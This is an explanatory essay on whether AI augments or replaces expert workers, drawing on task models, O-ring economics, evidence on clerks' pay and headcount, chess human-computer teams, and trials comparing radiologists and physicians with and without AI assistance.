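# When AI Stops Augmenting Experts and Starts Replacing Them

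## What it means to say that AI augments experts

In the economics of work, augmentation means using AI so that a person still does or checks the work and gets more of it done. Economists and heads of AI companies have also made the stronger augmentation claim, that AI raises experts' productivity and the demand for them instead of replacing them. Most of the cases used to support it are jobs in which AI does some of the work and a person does the rest.

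*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a data scientist, whose job has five parts: defining the business question, finding and fetching the data, building the analysis pipeline, drafting a report, and presenting the findings. Each part is a task, a unit of work within a job. The tasks come in an order, since nobody can draft the report before the analysis exists. A task with a place in such an order is a step, and the full sequence, ending in a finished output, is a workflow.

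If the data scientist has an AI system draft the report, then reads and fixes the draft, that is augmentation. If the system also fetches the data and builds the pipeline, and she looks only at the final draft, no person does or checks those two steps. Demirer and colleagues call a run of AI steps checked only at the end an AI chain. The data scientist still has a job, because somebody must choose the question, check the draft and deal with the client. Partial automation covers all such arrangements, in which machines do some tasks and people must still do at least one. End-to-end automation begins when a system carries the whole workflow to its finished output and no person does or checks any step.

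Substitution, by contrast, is a fall in the demand for human labour because machines do the work instead. It can happen before AI automates the work end to end. If AI lets each of six data scientists finish in half the time, and the firm has no more questions than before, the firm needs only three of them, even though AI augments the work of all three.

### What the claim can mean

Saying that AI augments experts could mean that a person with AI does a given task faster or better (the task claim), that the job survives and pays more (the pay claim), or that the occupation keeps or adds workers (the headcount claim). These claims are easy to confuse, but one can be true while another is false.

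The task claim has good experimental support. Autor's (2026) lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 2023 trial in which Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang assigned 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations and gave a random subset access to ChatGPT. Access cut the average time from 27 minutes to 17 and raised grades by 18 percent. But a third of the people with ChatGPT reported handing in its first output unedited. Those who edited were active for only about three minutes after pasting in the text, and ChatGPT users as a group earned no higher grades than raw ChatGPT output. The professionals were faster and better with ChatGPT, but an employer might question what they added to its output. Noy and Zhang thought it was not obvious whether to read this as displacement or augmentation.

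Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) show in *Tasks at work* that a technology that makes workers more productive at some of their current tasks can still lower their real wages, especially if demand for those tasks is inelastic (customers buy little more when the price drops). They argue against using "augmenting technology" as a catchphrase for everything that works alongside labour.

Pay and headcount can also move in opposite directions. The best-known illustration comes from Autor and Thompson (2026), who open *Beyond Job Displacement* with two clerical jobs that computers transformed over the last four decades. Their underlying journal article, *Expertise* (2025), has the figures, with pay adjusted for inflation:

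| Occupation | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |

As automation took over parts of their work, accounting clerks became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks were automated. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic but left the difficult reconciliations, so the job required more expertise, fewer people qualified, and wages rose. Scanners and inventory systems took over tracking and price calculations, the skilled part of the job, and left counting and stocking. Almost anyone can do those tasks, so more people entered the occupation and wages fell. Across 303 US occupations, they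 find that a one standard deviation rise in the expertise a job requires is associated with an 18 percent rise in wages.

The explanation is persuasive but not conclusive. Autor and Thompson concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because each clerk could do more and employers did not need more bookkeeping. Their model rules this out by assuming elastic demand (a one percent price cut raises the quantity bought by more than one percent). They also assume that workers in the same occupation must still do the tasks that machines cannot. This second assumption is reasonable for clerks between 1980 and 2018, but whether it holds for AI is close to being the question at issue.

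### The standard task model

Most economists who study automation use some version of the same model. Acemoglu and colleagues trace its use in the study of inequality to a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. Those three argued that computers cheaply replace people in routine work, which a programmer can write down as step-by-step instructions, and complement people in non-routine problem-solving and communication. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later built this into a general theory.

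*Automation*, a review article by Restrepo (2023), treats making anything as completing a set of tasks. Making a car, for example, requires designing it, procuring the parts, assembling them and welding them. In this model, workers and machines are perfect substitutes within any single task, so only cost decides which of them does it. If a worker earns *w* an hour and completes *a* units of the task in that time, each unit costs *w/a*. A machine that costs *r* an hour and completes *b* units has a cost per unit of *r/b*, and it gets the task when *r/b* is less than *w/a*. Suppose a data scientist paid $80 an hour needs four hours to draft a report. Her draft costs $320, so a system that produces an acceptable draft for $15 gets the task, even if hers is better.

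Labour then loses the task, which Restrepo calls the displacement effect. The report also gets cheaper, which he calls the productivity effect, and the saving can raise demand for labour elsewhere in the business or the economy. The net effect on labour depends a good deal on the size of the saving. A system that drafts the report for $300 displaces as much labour as one that does it for $15, but saves only about 6 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this kind of automation "so-so" technology, and it is the worst case for workers. If the gains are modest and displaced workers cannot move to tasks that people still do, their real wages can fall.

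In the model, the main offset to automation is new tasks, meaning work that did not exist before and that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate the effects of both by comparing 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell 12 percent relative to other groups and its hours per person fell 8.2 percent. When a group gained 10 percent in new tasks, its relative wages rose 8.5 percent and its hours rose 26 percent. These are comparisons between groups, so they do not show whether workers as a whole came out ahead. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* finds that 18 percent of US workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. But new work tends to go to different people than those automation displaces, and Autor and Thompson note that displaced factory workers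 rarely became computer programmers.

Economists who use this model normally assume that tasks are technologically independent, so automating one doesn't change a worker's productivity at the others. This is a weakness when they apply the model to AI and experts. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas calls the assumption "almost certainly wrong for most real-world jobs." The model does allow tasks to complement each other through the market, since cheaper data work may lead a firm to commission more reports and want more presentations. But it leaves out any effect on how well the data scientist presents. Automating her data pipeline might improve her presentations by giving her more time to prepare, or worsen them because she no longer knows the data well enough to answer the client's questions.

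Economists have begun to build models in which tasks depend on one another. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb model O-ring production, in which one badly done task spoils the whole product. Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* (2026) considers workers who get better at some tasks by doing related ones. In that case, automating the first few tasks in a workflow adds little or no output, because people keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest.

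### Why exposure is not a forecast of job loss

The independence assumption also underlies the numbers that most people have seen in the news. *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI, tried to measure how much of American work large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could affect. It used O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and an early version of GPT-4 judged whether a language model could cut the time each task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. A task counted as directly exposed if the chatbot alone could do this, and as exposed with extra tools if somebody would first have to build software around the model. The paper's main measure counts directly exposed tasks fully and those exposed with extra tools as half.

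An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores. If raters marked the data scientist's report-drafting as directly exposed, the data-fetching and the pipeline as exposed with tools, and the other two steps as not exposed, the score with equal weights would be (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5, or 40 percent. Similar scores for the whole workforce produced the result that about 80 percent of US workers have at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent have at least half.

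That calculation does not count lost jobs. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that they did not distinguish technology that augments labour from technology that displaces it. They also warned that if jobs do not break down into tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Readers have still taken exposure to mean job loss. Imas gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who posted a weekend project ranking occupations by exposure. It went viral as a list of doomed jobs, and Karpathy had to explain that it was not one.

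A deeper problem with exposure scores is that they average across a job's tasks. Two jobs can both score 40 percent and face quite different futures, because the score doesn't show what the other 60 percent consists of or how it connects to the rest. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb argue that such averages overstate displacement when tasks complement each other. Averages can also understate displacement, as in Imas's example of long-haul truck drivers. They score lower than management consultants, but their job is mostly one task, so a system that masters driving would take over nearly all of it. The order of tasks also affects how much AI does. Demirer and colleagues compared workflows with the same share of exposed steps and found that AI actually does less of the work when those steps are scattered among steps that people have to do.

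AI's ability to do a task also doesn't mean that a firm will use it for that task. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) separates exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and the change in employment into distinct stages, each of which can stall. *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) finds that exposure alone explains 14 percent of the variation in AI adoption across occupations, while an index that also weighs workers' productivity against their pay, and includes the cost of using AI, explains almost 60 percent. The added factors are roughly the cost comparison central to the task model.

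Finally, the scores depend on which model does the scoring. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when another team gave the 2023 rubric to three newer models, the average exposure they assigned differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix thinking with physical work. Exposure scores can still help identify which occupations to examine, but they do not reliably predict what will happen in them. The paper also cites work in which a combination of five established measures explained about 30 percent of the differences in unemployment risk between occupations, far more than any single measure did.

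### Who makes the claim and who doubts it

David Autor is probably the economist most associated with the hopeful view. In The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), Autor and James Manyika of Google write that "It's one thing to automate tasks, quite another to automate whole jobs", and cite radiology as an example. They want developers to build tools that collaborate with experts rather than run without them. In February 2026, Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson similarly called for AI that makes "human skills and expertise more valuable" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?*, 2026). This is a proposal about what to build, and it leaves open the possibility that AI could make them less valuable instead.

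Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2026 that when 90 percent of a job is automated, "everyone does the 10 percent". He meant that the remaining tenth could grow to fill the day, with each worker producing far more. The remark surprised people because he had earlier warned of heavy white-collar job losses. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans takes it seriously but replies that if 90 percent of lawyers' work were automated, they might just have less legal work to do, and there might be fewer lawyers.

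Autor also raises the sharpest doubt in the 2026 lecture, where he asks students to imagine that everyone decided not to go to work today. "Would we be missed?" We would be as long as some tasks still need people, and the value of their labour grows along with the economy. Once machines can do every task, people could still work, but an hour of their labour would be worth only the computing power it saved, however rich the economy became.

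## Why automating part of a job can raise the value of the rest

Autor's argument that people matter as long as some tasks still need them also applies within a single job. If a worker has to do several things well for the result to be worth anything, machines that do some of them well can make the time she spends on the rest more valuable. This is the best economic case for the augmentation claim, and it starts from a paper that isn't about AI, Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993).

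### Kremer's O-ring model

The failure of a seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer argued that a lot of production works this way, with many tasks that all have to go right. In his model, each task has a quality between 0 and 1, such as the chance that a worker does it correctly. Expected output is the value of a perfect product multiplied by all of those qualities. If ten tasks each go right 99 percent of the time, the firm gets about 90 percent of its potential output. At 95 percent each, it gets about 60 percent of its potential, a third less.

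Extra quantity doesn't make up for poor quality in this kind of work. For example, two mediocre surgeons are not equivalent to one whose patients survive twice as often (Bessen, Denk and Meng, *The Remainder Effect*, 2022).

Because the qualities multiply, the tasks are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the others go well. Suppose the firm can raise the reliability of one task from 90 to 100 percent. That adds about 6 percent of potential output if each of the other nine tasks goes right 95 percent of the time, and about 9 percent if each goes right 99 percent of the time. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) extends Kremer's model to workers with two tasks each, and a worker's output still adds more to the firm when colleagues produce more. Replacing an unreliable colleague with a reliable machine should therefore make the remaining workers' output more valuable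 to the firm.

### What happens to the hours that machines free

Gans and Goldfarb apply Kremer's model, in which output is the product of the quality of each task, to the tasks of one worker and add a limit on her time. As Imas presents the model, she has *h* hours to divide among *n* tasks, and each hour on a task produces *a* units of quality. She produces the most by splitting her time evenly, because a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal (with ten hours and two tasks, 5 × 5 is more than 6 × 4). Each task then gets *h/n* hours and has quality *ah/n*, so output is (ah/n)ⁿ.

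Now the firm rents machines of quality θ to do *k* of the tasks. The worker stops doing those and divides her hours equally among the remaining *n* − *k*. Output becomes θᵏ × (ah/(n−k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

If a worker has ten tasks and ten hours, with *a* = 1 and θ = 1, each machine does its task exactly as well as she did when she had an hour for each.

| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Output | Marginal product of her time |
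|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 16 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 39.1 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | none | 1 | 0 |

The machines do five of the worker's ten tasks no better than she did, so the whole gain comes from the time they free. She can now spend two hours instead of one on each of the other five, which doubles the quality of each. Because the qualities multiply, output rises by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and can prepare better for a difficult negotiation.

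Machines can raise output even if they do the work less well than she did. In this example, if machines do five of the tasks, they need to be only a little more than half as good as she was, a much larger shortfall than the slight one Imas describes.

The quality a machine needs to raise output goes up with each task the firm automates, because fewer tasks remain to benefit from the freed time. The required quality is 0.39 for the first task, 0.82 for the sixth, 1.05 for the seventh and 2.5 for the ninth, so output in the table peaks at six automated tasks when θ is 1.

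When only the tenth task is left, she spends all ten hours on it and does it at quality *ah*, which is 10. If that task is automated too, she has no other task to spend the freed hours on. So automating it raises output only if the machine's quality, θ, is greater than the *ah* she reaches by spending her whole day on it.

But replacing the worker also saves her wage, so it can raise a firm's profit even when it lowers output. Suppose the machines cost almost nothing and her pay takes 60 percent of what the firm produces. With nine tasks automated, the firm keeps 40 percent of 10 × θ⁹, or 4θ⁹. With all ten automated, it keeps θ¹⁰. The firm gains from replacing her once θ passes 4, although she does the task better than the machine until θ reaches 10. The higher her share of output, the lower the θ at which replacing her becomes profitable. Because firms save the wage only when they automate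 the last task, they also have more reason to automate jobs that have few tasks left.

### Three results

Gans and Goldfarb draw three conclusions from the model, and the example shows how each comes about.

First, comparing a person and a machine one task at a time is not enough to decide which tasks to automate. In the standard model, the cheaper of the two gets each task, regardless of what happens in the rest of the job. In this example, a machine of quality 1 is worth using for the sixth task but not the seventh, even though the tasks are identical.

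Second, adoption tends to come in bundles. Suppose each machine costs three units of output to rent and the worker's pay stays the same. One machine adds 1.6 units, so a firm that tries a single tool will reject it. Two machines add about 5 units and cost 6, but five add 31 and cost 15. If machine quality improves smoothly from a low level, this firm automates nothing until θ reaches about 0.87, then automates five tasks at once. A disappointing pilot of one AI tool may therefore reveal little about what a full set would do. In *Workflows and Automation*, bundles also arise because workers get practice from related tasks, so automating the rest of a related group adds more output than automating the first few.

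Third, labour income can rise under partial automation. The tasks she still does are bottleneck tasks, which need a person and limit what the whole job can produce, and better work on the other tasks makes them more valuable. The last column of the table gives the marginal product of her time, the rate at which output grows as she works longer. With five tasks automated, it is 16 times what it was at the start. If her pay follows it, she earns much more.

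With nine tasks automated, though, the value of an extra hour of her time falls back to what it was before any automation if θ = 1. If θ = 2, it is 512 times as high. This is Amodei's case of a job that is 90 percent automated, and whether "the 10 percent" is a good job depends on how good the machines are at the rest. The 512 is not a forecast, since it comes from multiplying nine qualities together, but the economist Benjamin Jones also ties workers' gains to the quality of the machines. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), he argues that bottlenecks can make automation good for workers only if the machines vastly outperform them.

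Pay doesn't have to follow marginal product either. Gans notes that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is harder to predict, because the worker may be contributing more while the firm's alternative to employing her also improves.

### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is probably that quality rises in proportion to time, without limit. In the example, the worker eventually does her last task ten times as well as she first did it. In Kremer's model, quality can't exceed 1, which represents perfect work. If her work was already close to perfect with an hour per task, the extra hours add almost nothing and the focus mechanism disappears. Under the milder assumption that quality rises with the square root of time, automating five tasks raises output from 1 to 5.7 instead of 32, and the bar for automating the tenth task falls from 10 to about 3.2. Another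 day of thought may improve a legal strategy, but it won't improve a check that an invoice adds up. Where extra time can't improve the work, she can use it to produce more units, and then the firm's need for workers depends on how much more its customers will buy.

The model also assumes that every task is essential. If a job is instead a collection of separate services, and a bad result in one doesn't spoil the others, the standard model and average exposure scores are good enough guides. The assumption that the worker is equally productive at every task matters less. If she is better at some tasks than others, splitting her time evenly is still best, and the firm gives the machines her weakest tasks first.

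In the model, machines also need no supervision. If she had to spend half an hour checking each of the five automated tasks, she would have 7.5 hours left for her own five, and output would be 7.6 rather than 32. If each check took an hour, automation would bring no gain.

The model also gives the worker no choice about where the freed hours go. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans studies O-ring jobs in which workers can add time to tasks they enjoy. An employer who pays by the hour can set a minimum time for each task but cannot stop workers from spending longer on the ones they like. This gives the firm an extra reason to automate those tasks, because doing so limits the time workers spend on them. It also means that two jobs with the same payroll can differ in hours worked and in how workers divide their time among tasks.

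Finally, the argument assumes that the job stays fixed while machines take parts of it. Gans drops this assumption in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*. There, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so a firm that has the same person do the easy tasks pays an expert's wage for them. But if the firm splits the work, whoever takes over must reconstruct what the last person did. A machine with standardised interfaces makes a job easier to split, while a machine that only somebody with the context can operate tends to widen the job. If the firm splits the job, a worker who would have gained from the focus mechanism may lose the valuable remaining tasks to somebody else.

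There is some evidence that workers shift freed time to their remaining tasks. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) describes firm-level findings that higher average AI exposure reduces demand for labour, while exposure concentrated in a few tasks can increase it because workers move to the others. This is roughly what the focus mechanism predicts, and it is another reason not to rely on average exposure alone.

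### Which tasks the machines take

All ten tasks in the worked example are alike, so it doesn't matter which ones are automated. In real jobs, the choice can greatly affect pay, because a worker may become far more productive at her remaining tasks and still earn less if many other people can do them.

Autor and Thompson's explanation for the accounting and inventory clerks assumes that a person who can do a difficult task can also do the easier ones, but not the reverse. Once a machine takes over a task, the job no longer requires the expertise for it, so the hardest remaining task determines who can do the job. According to a slide from Autor's follow-up lecture at MIT (2026), when an occupation loses a quarter of its tasks, each worker produces more whether the lost tasks were expert or inexpert. Higher productivity therefore doesn't by itself determine whether pay rises or falls.

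The blog summary by Wladawsky-Berger gives two more cases. Navigation apps took over much of what a taxi driver had to know, and ride-hailing firms dropped the special licence requirement, so the number of drivers grew and their pay fell. Proofreaders used to compare manuscripts with typeset pages, fairly low-skilled work that digital proofs made unnecessary. The remaining proofreaders are fewer and better paid, and they work more like copy editors.

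To test the idea across the whole economy, Autor and Thompson needed to know which tasks each occupation had lost and how expert those tasks were. They compared the US government's 1977 job descriptions with those of 2018. Because the two catalogues describe the same task in different words, Autor and Thompson converted each description into numbers that represent its meaning and measured how close the descriptions were. This let them sort tasks into removed, retained and added. They then scored expertise by vocabulary, counting a description as expert if it was full of uncommon words from a particular field, such as engineering. This method avoids having anyone judge how difficult a task is, but it's a rough proxy because some skilled tasks, such as calming an angry customer, are described without rare words.

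Between 1980 and 2018, removing expert tasks from an occupation or adding inexpert ones predicted a fall in its relative wages and a rise in employment, and the opposite changes predicted the reverse. Separately, occupations that gained tasks employed more people and paid more, while those that lost tasks employed fewer people without a fall in wages. Autor and Thompson interpret a change in the number of tasks as a change in demand for the occupation, and a change in expertise as a change in the supply of people who can do it.

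Their most convincing test uses only information from before the change. For each occupation, they calculated how its average expertise would change if all of its 1977 routine tasks disappeared. The calculated change predicted both the actual change in expertise and the change in wages over the next four decades. This also helps explain why computers reduced employment in routine jobs without consistently reducing pay, since the routine tasks were the skilled part of some of those jobs and the less skilled part of others.

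Forecasting how AI will affect pay requires knowing which part of the job it automates. If AI builds a data scientist's pipeline and leaves her to present findings that any articulate colleague could present, her presentations may improve because she can focus on them, while competition lowers her wage.

### Pay offers after firms automate

Bessen, Denk and Meng looked for the effect in job advertisements, which list detailed skills (16,050 in their data) and often the pay offered. They treated a major jump in a firm's hiring of software developers as a sign that it was automating, and found 5,759 such events. Most involved business software, such as enterprise resource planning systems, which run a company's routine processes. They then compared changes in advertisements after these events with changes elsewhere.

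After automating, firms raised the pay they offered new hires by 8.7 percent, controlling for job characteristics. They also asked for more skills in every category. Both increases appeared in routine and non-routine jobs, and in jobs that require college and jobs that don't.

Bessen and colleagues explain this with the "remainder effect", which combines the standard task model with Kremer's multiplication. Machines do their tasks perfectly and raise potential output, so a human mistake on a remaining task loses more output than before, and the firm will pay more for people who make fewer mistakes. The effect doesn't depend on workers having more time, since each worker in the model does a single task. They give the example of bank tellers, whose sales and communication skills became more important when cash machines took over much of the cash handling. They also cite a study of highly automated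 textile mills around the world, which found that output per worker differed as much as sixfold, even between similar mills with identical equipment. The differences came from how well and how willingly people did the tasks that machines did not.

Employers were asking for more skills at the same time, so part of the 8.7 percent probably reflects better-qualified hires rather than higher pay for the same worker. The measure of automation is also indirect, and a firm that suddenly hires many developers may be changing in other ways that raise pay. The software left a lot of work for people, which the O-ring argument requires.

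The study supports the claim about pay more than the claim about headcount. After automating, the same firms hired fewer people for routine manual jobs and for jobs that don't require college, though they offered higher pay to those they did hire. The pay figures don't include the people they no longer hired.

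## When a human check stops improving the result

The machines in Gans and Goldfarb's model need no supervision. Real AI systems usually need it, so part of an expert's remaining work is checking what the system produces. The augmentation claim depends on this check making the person and machine together better than the machine alone. Many studies report only that experts do better with AI than without it, which can be true even when the AI does better still by itself. In that case, an employer gets the best results at the lowest cost by leaving the expert out.

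### A rule for keeping the check

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong, and a checker catches and corrects a share *c* of those errors. The checker also turns a correct output into a wrong one with probability *f*. On average, checking one output removes *e·c* errors and adds (1 − *e*)·*f* new ones. If each error costs *L* and each check costs *v*, the check pays when

(*e·c* − (1 − *e*)·*f*) × *L* > *v*

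Suppose a checker catches 60 percent of errors but introduces errors into 1 percent of correct outputs. Each error costs $1,000 and each check costs $15.

| Machine's error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 outputs | Correct outputs spoiled per 1,000 | Value of one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 9.5 | $20.50 |
| 4% | 24 | 9.6 | $14.40 |
| 2% | 12 | 9.8 | $2.20 |
| 1% | 6 | 9.9 | −$3.90 |

At an error rate of 5 percent the check is worth $20.50, so the firm keeps it. At 2 percent it is worth $2.20, so the firm drops it, even though the checker is just as skilled and costs the same. The check breaks even at an error rate of about 4.1 percent.

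Higher stakes can justify keeping the check. If an error costs $10,000 instead of $1,000, then at a 2 percent error rate the check is worth $22 and stays. But below an error rate of about 1.6 percent, this checker adds more errors than she removes, so the check makes results worse even if it is free, and higher stakes increase the damage. The argument that some decisions are too important to leave to a machine holds only while the checker removes more errors than she adds.

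An average error rate can also hide cases that need a person. Suppose the system with the 2 percent error rate is wrong 11 percent of the time on a tenth of its outputs and 1 percent of the time on the rest. Checking an output in the harder tenth is worth $57.10, while checking any other output loses $3.90. If the firm can tell the two groups apart, it should have the expert check only the harder tenth, which leaves her with a tenth of the checking.

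Firms rarely know these numbers. Once people are checking a system's work, the firm sees only the combined result, as Khosravi and Huo (2026) point out in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*. To find out whether the check still helps, the firm has to redo some tasks with the person alone and others with the machine alone, which takes expert time and computing power. A firm could easily keep a check that no longer helps, or drop one that still does.

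### How chess teams lost their lead

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match. The next year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster, in a match in which both could consult a computer during the games. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov recalls that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With computers they drew 3–3, because the machines now did the calculating, which had been Kasparov's advantage.

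Teams of people and computers later beat computers playing alone. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mix of people and machines. By Kasparov's account, the teams dominated even the strongest computers, and a strong player with an ordinary laptop could beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. Two American amateurs running three computers at once won the tournament. Kasparov credits their skill in directing the machines to look deeply into particular positions.

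The rule explains why this worked. Programs of that period calculated short sequences of moves extremely well but were weaker at long-term plans. Good players could recognise bad plans, so they caught many of the machine's errors (a high *c*). They left the calculation to the machine and therefore rarely spoiled its good moves (a low *f*).

Then the programs improved at planning too. In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, had beaten the leading engine Stockfish, winning 28 of 100 games and drawing the other 72. Some of its best moves gave up pieces for an advantage that appeared much later, and a person would be tempted to overrule them. With a machine like that, *e* and *c* are both low and *f* is high. In an ordinary game today, a player who overrules a top engine is far more likely to make the move worse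 than better.

It is less certain when people stopped helping chess engines than when they did help, because the big freestyle events petered out and left little head-to-head evidence. Correspondence chess, in which players may use engines and take days over a move, is probably where a person still has the best chance of adding something, but nearly all top games now end in draws, so any human contribution is hard to see. People still make a living from chess because audiences like to watch people play.

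### Teams in the laboratory

Unlike chess, most expert work has no clear winners. For a wider view, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the resulting 370 comparisons in standard deviations to put different tasks on one scale.

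The human-AI combination scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, a fairly large gain, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone. It scored 0.46 higher than people alone where people were better than the AI, and 0.54 lower than the AI alone where the AI was better. Comparing the combination with the better of two measured scores puts it at a slight disadvantage, since part of the better score's lead may be luck. But luck would lower the combination's relative score in both groups, so it can't explain why the combination did better in one and worse in the other.

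In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the AI was right 73 percent of the time in each task. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the combination reached 90 percent, so people must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and the combination 69 percent, so people must have changed at least 5 percent of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it.

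They also found that showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference. The type of task did matter. Combining people and AI reduced performance when people chose among fixed options. Results were better when people created something, such as a text or an image, but the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

Most of these experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments divided the work in advance so that the person and the AI each did the part they were better at. The review therefore provides much more evidence about checking than about dividing the work this way. It also leaves out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone.

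More recent work found similar results in medicine but not in all kinds of work. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed six clinical settings, and in each, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone. On a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, people working with the model did better than either people or the model alone.

### Why radiologists didn't gain from a better machine

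The most careful study of why a human check fails is probably *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026). They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals, and asked them to assess chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI system's estimated probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Because many of these conditions have no definitive test, Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

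The AI, which saw only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's and took about 4 percent longer, but they were no more accurate on average. Clinical history, however, brought their estimates 4 percent closer to the specialists' verdict.

Average performance did not change because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and got worse when its predictions were uncertain. They also got worse on cases they had confidently judged normal without AI.

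Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated it as an independent second opinion although both were based on the same image. If a faint shadow has already made a radiologist suspicious, an AI that reacts to the same shadow adds little new information, but she counts the shadow again. This double counting made some judgements worse than they would have been without AI, while underweighting alone would only have reduced its benefit.

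They then calculated who should read each X-ray for one common finding, cloudy patches in the lung, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing. If missing a case costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost all of them. Even when a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in only 51 percent of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment, they should work with it much more often, so better training might make working together worthwhile in more cases.

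The study used an image classifier that predates today's language models, and it considered one condition at a time. Agarwal and colleagues say it is an open question whether the result holds for generative AI, which can explain its reasoning and answer questions.

### Trials of physicians with language models

Several trials have since tested language models. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 92 percent. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial on patient care decisions, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not reliably beat the model alone.

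A better workflow narrows the gap between clinicians using AI and AI alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and a customised GPT made separate assessments, and the system then described where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when it went second, compared with 75 percent with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent, which was not significantly different from the score of either group using AI.

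| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird pictures (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 (Sánchez) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosis with a customised GPT (*From Tool to Teammate*) | 75% | 90% | 82–85% |

Only in the bird task, where people started out ahead, did the team beat both.

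*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested newer AI on messier cases, using real questions that general physicians had sent to specialists. Specialists rated the possible actions for benefit and harm. In the trial, 101 physicians each handled six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Both kinds of assistance improved the physicians' plans, but assisted physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone.

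The main reason was that physicians who used the AI often left out appropriate actions it had suggested. They exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average. Wu and colleagues calculate that if physicians had added the omitted suggestions to their own plans, the combination would have beaten both the physician and the AI. This calculation is the best evidence in these trials that a team could still be worth having, but the physicians did not achieve that result.

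Scoring may somewhat favor AI over clinicians. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) warns that scoring systems reward long, checklist-like answers when they penalize omissions more than unnecessary tests, whereas clinicians tend to write short notes about what matters most.

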